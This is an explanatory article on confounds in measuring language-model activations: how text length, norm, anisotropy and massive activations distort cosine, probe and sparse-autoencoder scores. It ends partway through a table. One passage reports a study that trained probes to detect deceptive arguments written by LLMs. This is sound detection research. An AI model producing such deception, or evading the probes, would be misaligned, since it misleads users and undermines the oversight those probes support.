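# Length, norm and position as confounds when measuring the geometry of language model activations

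## What do similarity and probe scores measure, and what else can move them?

A large language model turns text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and computes its output from them. Researchers compare these vectors to study what happens inside a model. If the vectors for two sentences point in nearly the same direction, researchers take this as a sign that the model treats the sentences as similar in meaning. If a simple classifier can separate the vectors of true statements from those of false ones, they take this as a sign that the model represents truth. Work on reasoning, translation and deception relies on the same few scores.

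These scores also depend on the number of tokens in a text, the size of the vectors, and a token's position in the text, all of which have little to do with meaning. A difference in text length can therefore look like a difference in meaning, or hide one.

### From a text to a single vector

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), describe the transformer as the standard architecture for processing them. A transformer is a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each token, called an activation (or "hidden state" in many papers), and the next layer computes new activations from these. In a model that works from left to right, a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

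Even a short text produces a lot of activation data. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, extracted activations at 33 layers of CodeLlama-7B, an open model for programming code. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token program yields about 13.5 million numbers across those layers.

The norm of an activation h is its size, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²), where d is how many numbers it has. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Textbooks also call the norm the length of the vector, which is different from the length of the text. A ten-token text can have activations with larger norms than a thousand-token text.

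To compare whole texts, researchers usually pick one layer and reduce its activations to one vector per text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) describes the two common ways to do this. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation, h_T, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that can depend on the entire text. Mean pooling averages the activations of all T tokens: (h₁ + … + h_T) / T. Researchers can also average over part of a text, as Wang and colleagues did separately for the first, middle and final third of each generated text.

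The choice of pooling method changes results. Wang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-14B write 128 tokens about each of 1,024 image captions, then measured how well its arrangement of the captions matched an image model's arrangement of the pictures. Averaging over the generated tokens gave a better match than any single token, but averaging over the prompt tokens gave no such gain. With last-token pooling, the result also depends on which token comes last. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, addressed this in part of their study by ending every sequence with a full stop.

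### The scores

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. It is high when both have large values in the same places, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it also favours vectors with large norms. When the vectors are simple counts of neighbouring words, frequent words have larger norms and come out as similar to everything. Cosine similarity removes this by dividing by both norms:

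cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity, the most common similarity score in the field, divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their norms so that the norms don't affect the score. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite).

Take a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3). The cosine of a and b is 1, because b is just a doubled; the cosine of a and c is 0.96. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance gives the opposite ranking: b is 5 away from a, and c only 1.4. Haim and McNamee write out why the two measures can disagree:

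‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos(a, b)

Distance mixes norm with direction, and cosine keeps direction only.

Researchers often compare a text with a group of texts instead of a single one. The centroid of a group is the average of its vectors, and the score of a new text is its cosine to that average. The vectors (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1) have the centroid (2, 1), and a new text at (1, 2) has a cosine of 0.80 to it. Although cosine ignores the norms of the two vectors it compares, norm still affects this score, because (4, 0) has the largest norm in the group and so has the most influence on the centroid's direction. If the researcher first scales all three vectors to norm 1, the same new text scores 0.90. Haim and McNamee scaled their vectors this way before averaging, in an experiment meant to isolate direction. Diera and colleagues compared two centroids, taking the cosine between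 the average of all programs in one programming language and the average of all programs in another.

A linear probe is fitted to labelled examples, such as activations from true and false statements. The fitting procedure chooses a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b, where h is the activation, is high for one class and low for the other. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the score into a probability. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the activation (1, 1) has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Doubling the activation to (2, 2) raises the probability to 0.88, though the direction has not changed. The norm of a raw activation can therefore change its probe score, while the cosine between two vectors does not depend on their norms.

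In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than guessing on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on versions trained for reasoning. We can conclude from this accuracy that the two sets of activations differ along some direction, but not what the difference consists of. Haim and McNamee also caution that, when producing its output, a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can extract.

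Unlike accuracy, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off between the classes. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, computed as the fraction of positive–negative pairs in the right order, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three false answers (the positive examples) score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on a falsehood probe and two true answers score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the false answers have 60, 45 and 30 tokens and the true ones have 35 and 20, token count alone also gives 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on order, a researcher can always compute it for token count and compare it with the probe's.

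### Anisotropy

In most language models, activations for unrelated texts have a cosine well above 0 because they share a common direction, a tendency known as anisotropy. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, documented the pattern in three early models and described the activations as lying in a "narrow cone". In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, two uses of one word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair, so Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity.

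Unrelated activations also tend to have high cosine similarity in newer models, though how high varies a great deal. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.99 between random activations in Qwen3-8B. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. Diera and colleagues found values between 0.74 and 0.98 in three code models, depending on model and layer. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) links the tendency to attention, which passes information between tokens, and concludes that it affects almost all transformers. However, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) gives an average of only about 0.2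 between different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in Pythia. Some of the variation may come from pooling, since that last paper used final activations while Diera and colleagues averaged over whole programs.

When the baseline cosine is 0.95 or more, all the differences a researcher cares about have to fit into the last few hundredths of the scale, so a confound that shifts a cosine by 0.02 has a large effect.

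### Three routes for token count

A nuisance variable is a property that affects a score but isn't what the researcher wants to measure. Token count is the most common one in this field, and it can affect a result through the score's arithmetic, the model, or the dataset.

Suppose a model answers 200 quiz questions and gets half of them right. Its wrong answers average 60 tokens and its right ones 20. A researcher mean-pools the activations over each answer and computes the cosine between the result and the centroid of activations from a large collection of ordinary text. The cosine averages 0.93 for wrong answers and 0.88 for right ones. The researcher concludes that the model falls back on a generic internal state when it does not know the answer, but the difference in length could also explain the gap.

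Averaging alone could produce this gap. Averaging 60 activations cancels more of the variation between tokens than averaging 20 does, so the result lies closer to the direction that all activations share, and to any centroid that contains that direction. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, reproduced the effect without a language model. They generated random vectors around a common offset, averaged different numbers of them, and found that cosine similarity rose with the number averaged.

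Suppose the researcher switches to last-token pooling. This removes the averaging, but the last activation of a wrong answer comes after 59 other answer tokens instead of 19, and it may partly encode its position in the text. A result from Mitra and Kumar suggests this. They paired 400 captions of varying length with the same image of random noise in CLIP, a model that matches text to pictures. Caption length accounted for 21% of the variance in cosine similarity when a single end-of-text token represented the caption, but under 1% with mean pooling. They attribute this to attention over contexts of different sizes. That is plausible, but longer captions also contain more words to match or mismatch, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of token count.

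The dataset can also affect the score, because its wrong answers are three times as long as its right ones. Length differences in real datasets can be even larger. Diera and colleagues compared programs written for the same pool of competition problems, and the average solution had about 280 characters in Python and about 1,700 in Rust.

Length produces the false finding only when the score depends on token count and the two classes differ in their spread of lengths. If the spreads match, token count mostly adds noise to both classes alike. To test whether averaging alone produces the gap, the quiz researcher could replace every activation with a random vector, keeping the common offset and the token counts, and check whether a gap remains. The researcher could also cut every answer to its first 20 tokens and drop the shorter ones, which would equalise the counts and positions for the mean-pooled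 score. Any remaining gap could not come from the number of tokens averaged, though the opening of a long answer may still differ from the whole of a short one.

### Confounder, mediator or mere correlate

A researcher who finds that token count correlates with both wrongness and the score will want to hold it constant, for example by comparing only answers of similar length (binning) or by removing its linear effect (partial correlation). Whether that is right depends on what caused the correlations.

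A confounder affects both the concept and the score. For example, some of the quiz questions might come with a long passage to read. A longer passage makes a mistake more likely, and it also changes the activations of whatever follows it. Wrong answers would then get different scores even if being wrong had no effect on the activations, so the researcher should hold passage length constant. Holmström and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked whether models that represent different languages in a shared way are also better at carrying a skill learned in English over to other languages. Within most model families, larger models do better on both, so size alone could produce the link. The team removed the effect of size and also checked for differences between model families and between tasks. Only one of four scores for sharing held up under all these controls, and its rank correlation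 with transfer was 0.90.

A mediator is a variable that the concept affects and that in turn affects the score. For example, a model that lacks the answer may hedge and elaborate, which would explain why its wrong answers run to 60 tokens. Answer length would then be partly a consequence of what the researcher is studying. Holding it constant would remove part of the real effect, and the researcher might wrongly report that wrong answers look no different from right ones. Controlling for length is still correct when testing whether an activation-based error detector offers anything beyond counting tokens, because that test requires answers of equal length, whatever made them long.

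A mere correlate varies with the concept but doesn't affect the score. For example, if human graders spent more time on wrong answers, grading time will correlate with the cosine, but it can't have changed activations the model computed before grading. Controlling for grading time therefore corrects nothing, and it can remove much of the signal the researcher was looking for, because grading time is close to a stand-in for wrongness.

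A researcher cannot tell from correlations alone whether length is a confounder or a mediator, because both can produce the same pattern in the data and the same partial correlation. The researcher has to know what determined the lengths of the texts, or else intervene, for example by requiring the model to answer in exactly 30 tokens. This holds length constant, but a model with no room to elaborate may no longer be doing what it did when it gave a wrong answer in 60 tokens.

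## Why does averaging over more tokens raise a cosine?

Averaging alone could have given the longer answers in the quiz example their higher cosine, because averaging over more tokens cancels more of the variation between them and leaves the vector they all share. Mitra and Kumar derived a formula for this effect, tested it on several models, and argued that it undermines well-known findings about how models handle different languages.

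### The formula

Mitra and Kumar write the activation of token i as the sum of two parts:

h_i = μ + σε_i

Here μ is the shared vector, ε_i is random noise made of d independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the scale of the noise. Averaging over n tokens gives

h̄ = μ + (σ/√n) ε

where ε is noise of the same size as a single token's. Every token contains the same μ, so μ comes through unchanged. The noise has positive and negative values that partly cancel, and it shrinks by a factor of √n.

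In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any fixed vector. The shared vector and the remaining noise therefore form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with h̄ as the long side. The noise has a squared norm of about σ²d/n, so ‖h̄‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. The cosine between h̄ and μ is the side along μ divided by the long side:

cos(h̄, μ) ≈ ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n) = 1 / √(1 + ρ/n), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

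The quantity ρ is the squared norm of one token's noise divided by the squared norm of the shared vector.

For two independent texts with m and n tokens, the noise in one is almost at right angles to the noise in the other. Only μ contributes to the dot product, and dividing by both norms gives

cos(x̄, ȳ) ≈ 1/√(1 + ρ/m) × 1/√(1 + ρ/n)

Both factors rise with token count.

Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors with d = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1, which makes ρ = 4,096/100 = 40.96. With these values, the cosine to μ is 0.44 for an average of 10 tokens, 0.84 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000. The cosine between two unrelated "texts" is 0.20 when both have 10 tokens, 0.71 when both have 100 and 0.96 when both have 1,000. The vectors have no meaning, so the whole rise comes from averaging. The simulation used 200 pairs, each with one text of 100 tokens and another of 100 to 333. For these lengths,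 the formula gives cosines from 0.71 to 0.79.

### How large the effect is

The size of the effect depends on ρ. The formula also gives the average cosine between two single tokens, 1/(1 + ρ), which is the usual measure of anisotropy.

| ρ | Cosine between two single tokens | Cosine to μ, 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Rise from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
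| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 40.96 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Averaging raises the cosine most at intermediate values of ρ and not at all at either extreme. When the shared vector dominates, a single token already points along μ, so there is little for averaging to cancel. When there is no shared vector, the averages of unrelated texts stay at right angles to each other however many tokens they include.

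This conflicts with part of Mitra and Kumar's account. They write that "the artifact scales linearly in anisotropy", based on an approximation that holds when ρ is small compared with the token counts:

cos(x̄, ȳ) ≈ 1 − ½ρ(1/m + 1/n)

The shortfall from 1 is proportional to ρ, but ρ falls as the shared vector gets stronger, so more anisotropy means a smaller effect over this range. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) provides evidence from real encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector. Compared with the models they started from, encoders fine-tuned for this task tend to have a higher average cosine between the tokens of a text and a lower ratio of token scatter to the squared norm of the text's mean.

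The simulation isn't very anisotropic either, since two of its single tokens have an average cosine of only 0.02. The written model assumes that ‖μ‖ is much larger than σ√d, but in the simulation ‖μ‖ is 10 and σ√d is 64. In the middle layers of GPT-2, where Ethayarajh found an average cosine of 0.6 between random words, ρ would be about 0.67. The cosine to μ would then be 0.97 at 10 tokens and 0.997 at 100. That rise of 0.03 is much smaller than the simulated one, but it is still enough to matter when all the cosines are close to 1.

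### What changes with real text

The formula treats every text as a random sample from the same pool, so any two texts reach a cosine of 1 if they are long enough. Real texts have topics. Suppose that the tokens of one text vary around their own average vector a, and those of the other around b. The same steps then lead to

cos(x̄, ȳ) ≈ cos(a, b) × 1/√(1 + ρ_a/m) × 1/√(1 + ρ_b/n)

where ρ_a and ρ_b compare each text's noise with its own average vector. The first factor is what the researcher wants to know, and the other two come from averaging. A first factor of 0.96 for both kinds of answer and a ρ of 3.7 reproduce the scores in the quiz example exactly (0.93 at 60 tokens and 0.88 at 20). That ρ corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2 between single tokens, so the gap doesn't require an extreme model.

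*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tested the effect of length on real writing by cutting 20,000 online comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The writers and topics were the same at every length, but the overall similarity of the comments rose with length, from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 in an encoder called BGE. In a second model, DeBERTa, the average cosine between random comments was 0.879 when both had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120.

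The DeBERTa cosines rise less than the simple formula predicts. The long comments have at least eight times as many words as the short ones, so ρ/n should be at most an eighth as large, which would put their cosine at 0.983 or above. Topics would explain the difference, because averaging over more of a text doesn't remove its topic.

Neighbouring tokens also aren't independent. If the noise in one token resembles the noise in the next, a second token cancels less of it, and the average behaves as if the text were shorter. The effective number of tokens is roughly

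n_eff = n / (1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …))

where r_k is the correlation between the noise of tokens k places apart. If the correlation is 0.5 for adjacent tokens and halves with each further step, the correlations add up to 1 and n_eff is n/3. In the simulated setting, 100 such tokens would give a cosine to μ of 0.67 instead of 0.84, and 1,000 would give 0.94 instead of 0.98. The cosine still rises with token count, but it starts lower and takes longer to level off.

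*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that activations at different positions in a text remain correlated after the average is removed, and more strongly in deeper layers. The paper attributes this to abstract features, such as a topic, that stay the same over a long stretch of text. Removing such features lowered the correlations significantly, while removing a feature that doesn't persist did not. Two texts of 200 tokens can therefore have very different effective token counts, and the same text can have a lower effective count in a deep layer than in a shallow one.

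As an extreme case, a sentence pasted five times in a row has five times as many tokens, but if each copy produced the same activations, averaging over all five would cancel no more noise than averaging over one. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) compares repeated sentences with passages in their original order and with random sentences strung together. It argues that pooling and changes of meaning within a text may cause much of what researchers attribute to length. This fits the formula if n stands for the amount of independent material in a text.

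The formula also assumes that the noise has the same statistical properties throughout a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes a way to check this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by taking the cosine between each token's activation and those of the tokens 5 to 20 places before it, then checking whether the pattern changes along the sequence. These raw cosines can't be used as r_k, though, because they include the effect of the shared vector as well as any correlation in the noise.

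### Python proximity

Mitra and Kumar's main experiment uses HumanEvalPack, 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They ran the solutions through four code models, mean-pooled the activations, and averaged the resulting cosines over the middle half of the layers. For each problem they computed "Python proximity", the similarity of the other languages to Python minus their average similarity to the languages in the set. They tried to predict this proximity from the length ratio, the smaller token count divided by the larger.

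The length ratio alone explained 52% of the variance in Python proximity in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 67% in CodeLlama-13B, 72% in CodeLlama-7B and 75% in CodeLlama-7B-Python. The range of syntax-tree depths across the solutions and the share of tokens the programs have in common explained almost no additional variance. The standardised coefficient of the length ratio ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the four models.

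The paper attributes this to the compactness of Python, which has the lowest average token count of the four languages, and says that length ratios below 1 "mechanically inflate cosine similarity to Python". The formula predicts the opposite. Shorter texts keep more noise, so Python should look like an outlier. If a Python solution has 100 tokens and the other three have 150 each, then with ρ = 40.96, Python's cosine to any of the others is 0.75, while the others have a cosine of 0.79 with each other.

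The positive coefficient is consistent with the formula but not with the explanation. Python proximity was highest on problems where the solutions had similar token counts, and lowest where they differed most. Length and Python proximity are closely related, but this relationship would hide a special role for Python, not create one. If Python looked privileged in these models despite being compact, averaging noise can't be the reason.

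The relation may not come from averaging alone. When a Python solution is much shorter than the Go solution, it often does something different, such as calling a built-in function where the Go program uses a loop. Such pairs should score lower on any good measure of content similarity, which would also produce a positive coefficient. Syntax-tree depth and shared tokens are only coarse controls for these differences.

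Mitra and Kumar reply that a real difference in content should show up under any valid similarity score, so they repeated the CodeLlama-7B analysis with linear CKA. CKA compares two tables of activations without averaging over tokens. The rows of one table must correspond to the rows of the other, so Mitra and Kumar kept only tokens spelled the same in both programs.

| Score (CodeLlama-7B) | Variance in Python proximity explained by all three predictors | Coefficient of the length ratio |
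|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled cosine | 72% | +0.86 |
| RV coefficient (another score for whole tables) | 30% | +0.51 |
| Linear CKA | 13% | −0.37 |

The authors conclude that Python looks like a hub under cosine and an outlier under CKA. The reversed sign doesn't establish this, because the coefficient describes how Python proximity changes with the length ratio from one problem to the next. It doesn't measure whether Python is close to the other languages on average, since standardising the variables removes the averages. A coefficient of −0.37 also means that some relation to length remains.

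The contrast was sharper when the length ratio was used to predict raw similarity between languages instead of Python proximity. It explained 60–79% of the variance in cosine across the four models and at most 5% of the variance in CKA. This is good evidence that the relation between length and similarity depends on the similarity score. It doesn't show whether averaging or differences in content cause the relation, because restricting the comparison to matching tokens (such as brackets, numbers and variable names) removes both.

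### Sentences and captions

Mitra and Kumar ran the same comparison on translated sentences in Mistral-7B, a general language model. The length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine for 442 English–French pairs and 33% for 428 English–German pairs. It explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA for either language pair. They attribute the higher German figure to compound words, which take more tokens.

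These percentages have no sign, and the formula depends on token counts through 1/m + 1/n, not on the length ratio. A pair of 10-token sentences and a pair of 1,000-token texts both have a length ratio of 1, but the formula gives them very different cosines. The paper treats the difference |1/m − 1/n| as the relevant signal, but this is zero for both pairs. If the English sentence stays fixed and its translation gets longer, the length ratio falls while the formula's cosine rises. A regression on the token counts would have been a more direct test.

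Translations also aren't independent draws, because a sentence and its translation share content. That content belongs to the first factor of the extended formula and raises their cosine at every length. If the simulated texts shared a second vector, orthogonal to μ and with the same norm, two 100-token texts would have a cosine of 0.83 instead of 0.71. Averaging still has an effect, but it is confounded with any variation in how closely the sentences match, and loose translations may well differ more in token count than literal ones.

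The average CKA between matching tokens was 0.9997 for both language pairs. Among the code models it ranged from 0.52 in CodeLlama-7B-Python to 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B. Mitra and Kumar take this as evidence that representations of different languages do converge, and that only the special status of one language was an artifact of using cosine. But we can't read 0.9997 as convergence without knowing what unrelated sentences score. The CKA formula in their paper does not subtract the mean of each table. Without this subtraction, a strong shared vector alone pushes CKA towards 1, even for unrelated sentences.

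Their test on CLIP gave a different pattern. Caption length mattered when they used a single end-of-text token, but hardly at all with mean pooling. They attribute the weak effect under mean pooling to CLIP's low anisotropy, which they say makes ρ small. But a weak shared vector makes ρ large, and when ρ is moderate, increasing it strengthens the effect.

The extended formula suggests a simpler explanation for the CLIP result. Each caption was compared with the same vector v, which came from an image of random noise, so the expected cosine is cos(μ, v) / √(1 + ρ/n). If the average caption is nearly at right angles to v, the cosine stays near zero at any length, and the result is little evidence about anisotropy.

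Mitra and Kumar also report that explained variance is highest in the code models, lower in Mistral and near zero in mean-pooled CLIP, and they link this ordering to anisotropy. But explained variance is a poor measure of the size of the effect. Length can explain 75% of the variance even when the cosines differ by only 0.01 in total, and the percentage also depends on how much token counts vary in each dataset.

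### Did the pivot claims rest on mean-pooled cosine?

A pivot language is one that a model uses internally regardless of the language it reads or writes. Mitra and Kumar name four works whose claims about pivots they doubt, two on English and two on code. They describe mean-pooled cosine as the main measure in this work, which is wrong for the two papers on English.

A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to earlier layers. The researchers gave Llama-2 models prompts with a one-word answer, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, and applied the lens to the activation of the last prompt token. In the translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had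 a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

This method doesn't average over tokens. Both probabilities come from the same activation, so the English and Chinese versions can't differ in token count. Wendler and colleagues did compute cosines, but between that single activation and the vectors the model uses to score output words. They cautiously proposed that the middle layers represent concepts with a bias towards English, without literally translating into it first.

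In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to whole generated sentences. They counted a word as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. For Mandarin, the share of such words ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. They also added vectors to the activations to push the output towards a topic, and found that vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the target language. They used cosine only to compare these topic vectors. They list differences in token count between languages as a complication, but their main evidence doesn't depend on the averaging formula.

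The two code papers are harder to assess because the titles in Mitra and Kumar's reference list don't match the closest works by the same groups, so Mitra and Kumar may have meant other papers. One of these closest works, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025), uses mean-pooled cosine to compare solutions to the same problem in different programming languages at every layer. Similarity was highest in layers 8–15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31–43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a linear probe for syntax was least accurate within the same ranges. From this, Yin, Gu and Shen inferred "concept layers" that represent what a program does independently of its language, which is different from claiming that Python is the pivot.

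Token counts are the same at every layer, so length alone can't produce a peak in the middle layers. But ρ can change between layers, which would change the effect of averaging, so interpreting the peak requires a comparison with unrelated programs at each layer.

The other work, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025), bases its evidence for English on the logit lens, applied while two Llama-family models translated between programming languages. English keywords were the most prominent in the intermediate layers. To compare programming languages with each other, the researchers used a weighted average over tokens and counted how often a program had a higher cosine with its own translation than with any other program. Length can still affect this count, because long programs tend to have higher cosines with everything.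 But C# was the best-aligned language overall and Python aligned less well than the others, so the researchers didn't report a Python pivot that the length effect could explain.

Other evidence for an English default also avoids mean pooling. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) uses activations at single positions and the logit lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. In one test with Norwegian Nynorsk as the target language, the logit-lens probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In the patching results, the shift towards English and Latin script started at the same layer.

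Some evidence for Python's special role comes from model behaviour rather than similarity scores. *Programming Language Confusion* (2025) reports that code models asked for one programming language often write in another, frequently Python.

Diera and colleagues retested the geometry of programming languages. Before any correction, pairs of languages with a larger difference in program length were less similar, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.49 in absolute value. Similarity between code and English problem descriptions had a correlation with length as high as 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder.

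Averaging noise can't explain the first of these results, because it compares centroids, and even the smallest centroid is an average over 369 programs. At 100 tokens per program, that is 36,900 tokens, enough to bring the formula's cosine above 0.999 in the simulated setting. Either program length affects the activations themselves, or languages with longer programs differ in other ways.

They then kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters and subtracted the mean activation. The length limit reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest average program lengths across languages from about 6 to 1.6. No programming language was central in all three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English, and Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest away. The remaining differences in length don't account for this order, since C++ had the shortest programs in the matched set and was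 still among the farthest from English.

Diera and colleagues also mapped programs in two languages into the activation space of a third, and measured how well this helped to find solutions to the same problem. The programs weren't matched for length. Python ranked tenth of eleven as the intermediate language between two programming languages, but second, behind Ruby, between English and code. Together, these results are consistent with Python being close to English but not at the centre of the programming languages.

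## When does activation norm distort a score, and when does it carry information?

Real activations vary much more from token to token than the averaging formula assumes, since it treats every token of a text as an equally noisy copy of one shared vector. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms three quarters of the way through seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm was almost five times the mean across all the tokens in prompts, but only 7% of the mean across the last tokens of prompts.

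Much of this difference comes from the first few tokens, which can have very large norms, so including or excluding them can completely change a result. Some researchers also treat the norm itself as evidence, for example that a model is reasoning hard or lacks relevant knowledge.

### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, most often the first. Other tokens attend strongly to such a position almost regardless of which word is there, so researchers call it an attention sink.

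Suppose two activations have unrelated content, and the content part of each has norm 10. If both also have the value 50 in the same extra coordinate, their dot product is 50² = 2,500 and each has a squared norm of 2,500 + 100 = 2,600. Their cosine is 2,500/2,600 = 0.96. In general, if the shared value is c, the content parts have norm r and the cosine between the content parts is s, then

cos(a, b) = (c² + r²s) / (c² + r²)

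With c = 50 and r = 10, the cosine can only range from 0.92, for exactly opposite content, to 1, for identical content.

A massive value in only one of two activations lowers their cosine. If their content is identical but only one has the extra 50, the cosine is 0.20.

With mean pooling, a massive first token also makes cosine fall as texts get longer, because averaging over more tokens dilutes its value. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, the other tokens are zero there, and the average content of each text has norm 10. The pooled value is then 1,000 divided by the token count. Two unrelated texts would have a cosine of 0.96 if both had 20 tokens, 0.74 at 60 and 0.20 at 200. Mitra and Kumar describe the opposite effect, in which cosine rises with token count because every token contains the shared vector. Which effect is stronger depends on the sizes of the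 shared vector and the first token's value. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids the dilution.

Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), who cite this result in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in scores based on variance.

### Which scores respond to norm

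| Score | Effect of doubling one activation | Effect of adding the same large coordinate to every activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Doubles | Rises by the square of the coordinate |
| Euclidean distance | Usually changes | None |
| Cosine between two activations | None | Moves towards 1 |
| Cosine to a centroid of raw activations | None if it is the activation being compared, but a change if it belongs to the group | Moves towards 1 |
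| Linear probe on raw activations | w · h doubles | None, once the constant b adjusts |
| Linear probe on activations of norm 1 | None | Differences in content shrink |
| Share of variance explained | The activation counts for roughly four times as much | None |

Norm affects the cosine to a centroid because activations with larger norms contribute more to the centroid's direction. The activations sum to ‖h₁‖u₁ + ‖h₂‖u₂ + …, where each u is the unit vector in one activation's direction. If 99 texts have norm 10 and all point the same way, and one text has norm 1,000 and points at right angles to them, the centroid has a cosine of only 0.70 to the 99 texts. If every text is first scaled to norm 1, the cosine is above 0.999. Mean-pooling a text likewise gives more weight to tokens with larger norms.

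In the last column of the table, the large coordinate has the same value at every position. If it is large only at some positions, it also affects distances and dominates the variance. For example, if 100 activations have content of norm 10 and only one also has a coordinate of 1,000, that coordinate accounts for about 99% of the total variance.

### Small reported errors that hide large ones

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one tool that researchers judge by variance. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers train it to reproduce the activations closely, hoping each feature will correspond to something meaningful, such as a topic.

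Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, allowing 64 active features per token. In the models' middle layers, the first principal component (PC1) explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This was caused by a very small fraction of tokens with exceptionally large norms. In GPT-2, they made up 1.4% of the tokens in one sample, and in Qwen-2.5-7B they made up 1.9%.

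The usual measure of an SAE's error is the share of variance it leaves unexplained. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, this error splits into two parts:

total error = w₁ × (error along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (error outside PC1)

SAEs reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all of their reconstruction error lies outside it. The fraction of variance left unexplained outside PC1 is therefore about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported fraction for all variance, where w₁ is PC1's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, which gives a factor of about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The 1/(1 − w₁) approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models tested.

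The following figures come from five of the models. The last two columns give the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Its share without the first token | Reported error | Error outside PC1 | Top 50 found again | After removing PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 14% | 5.5% | 73% |
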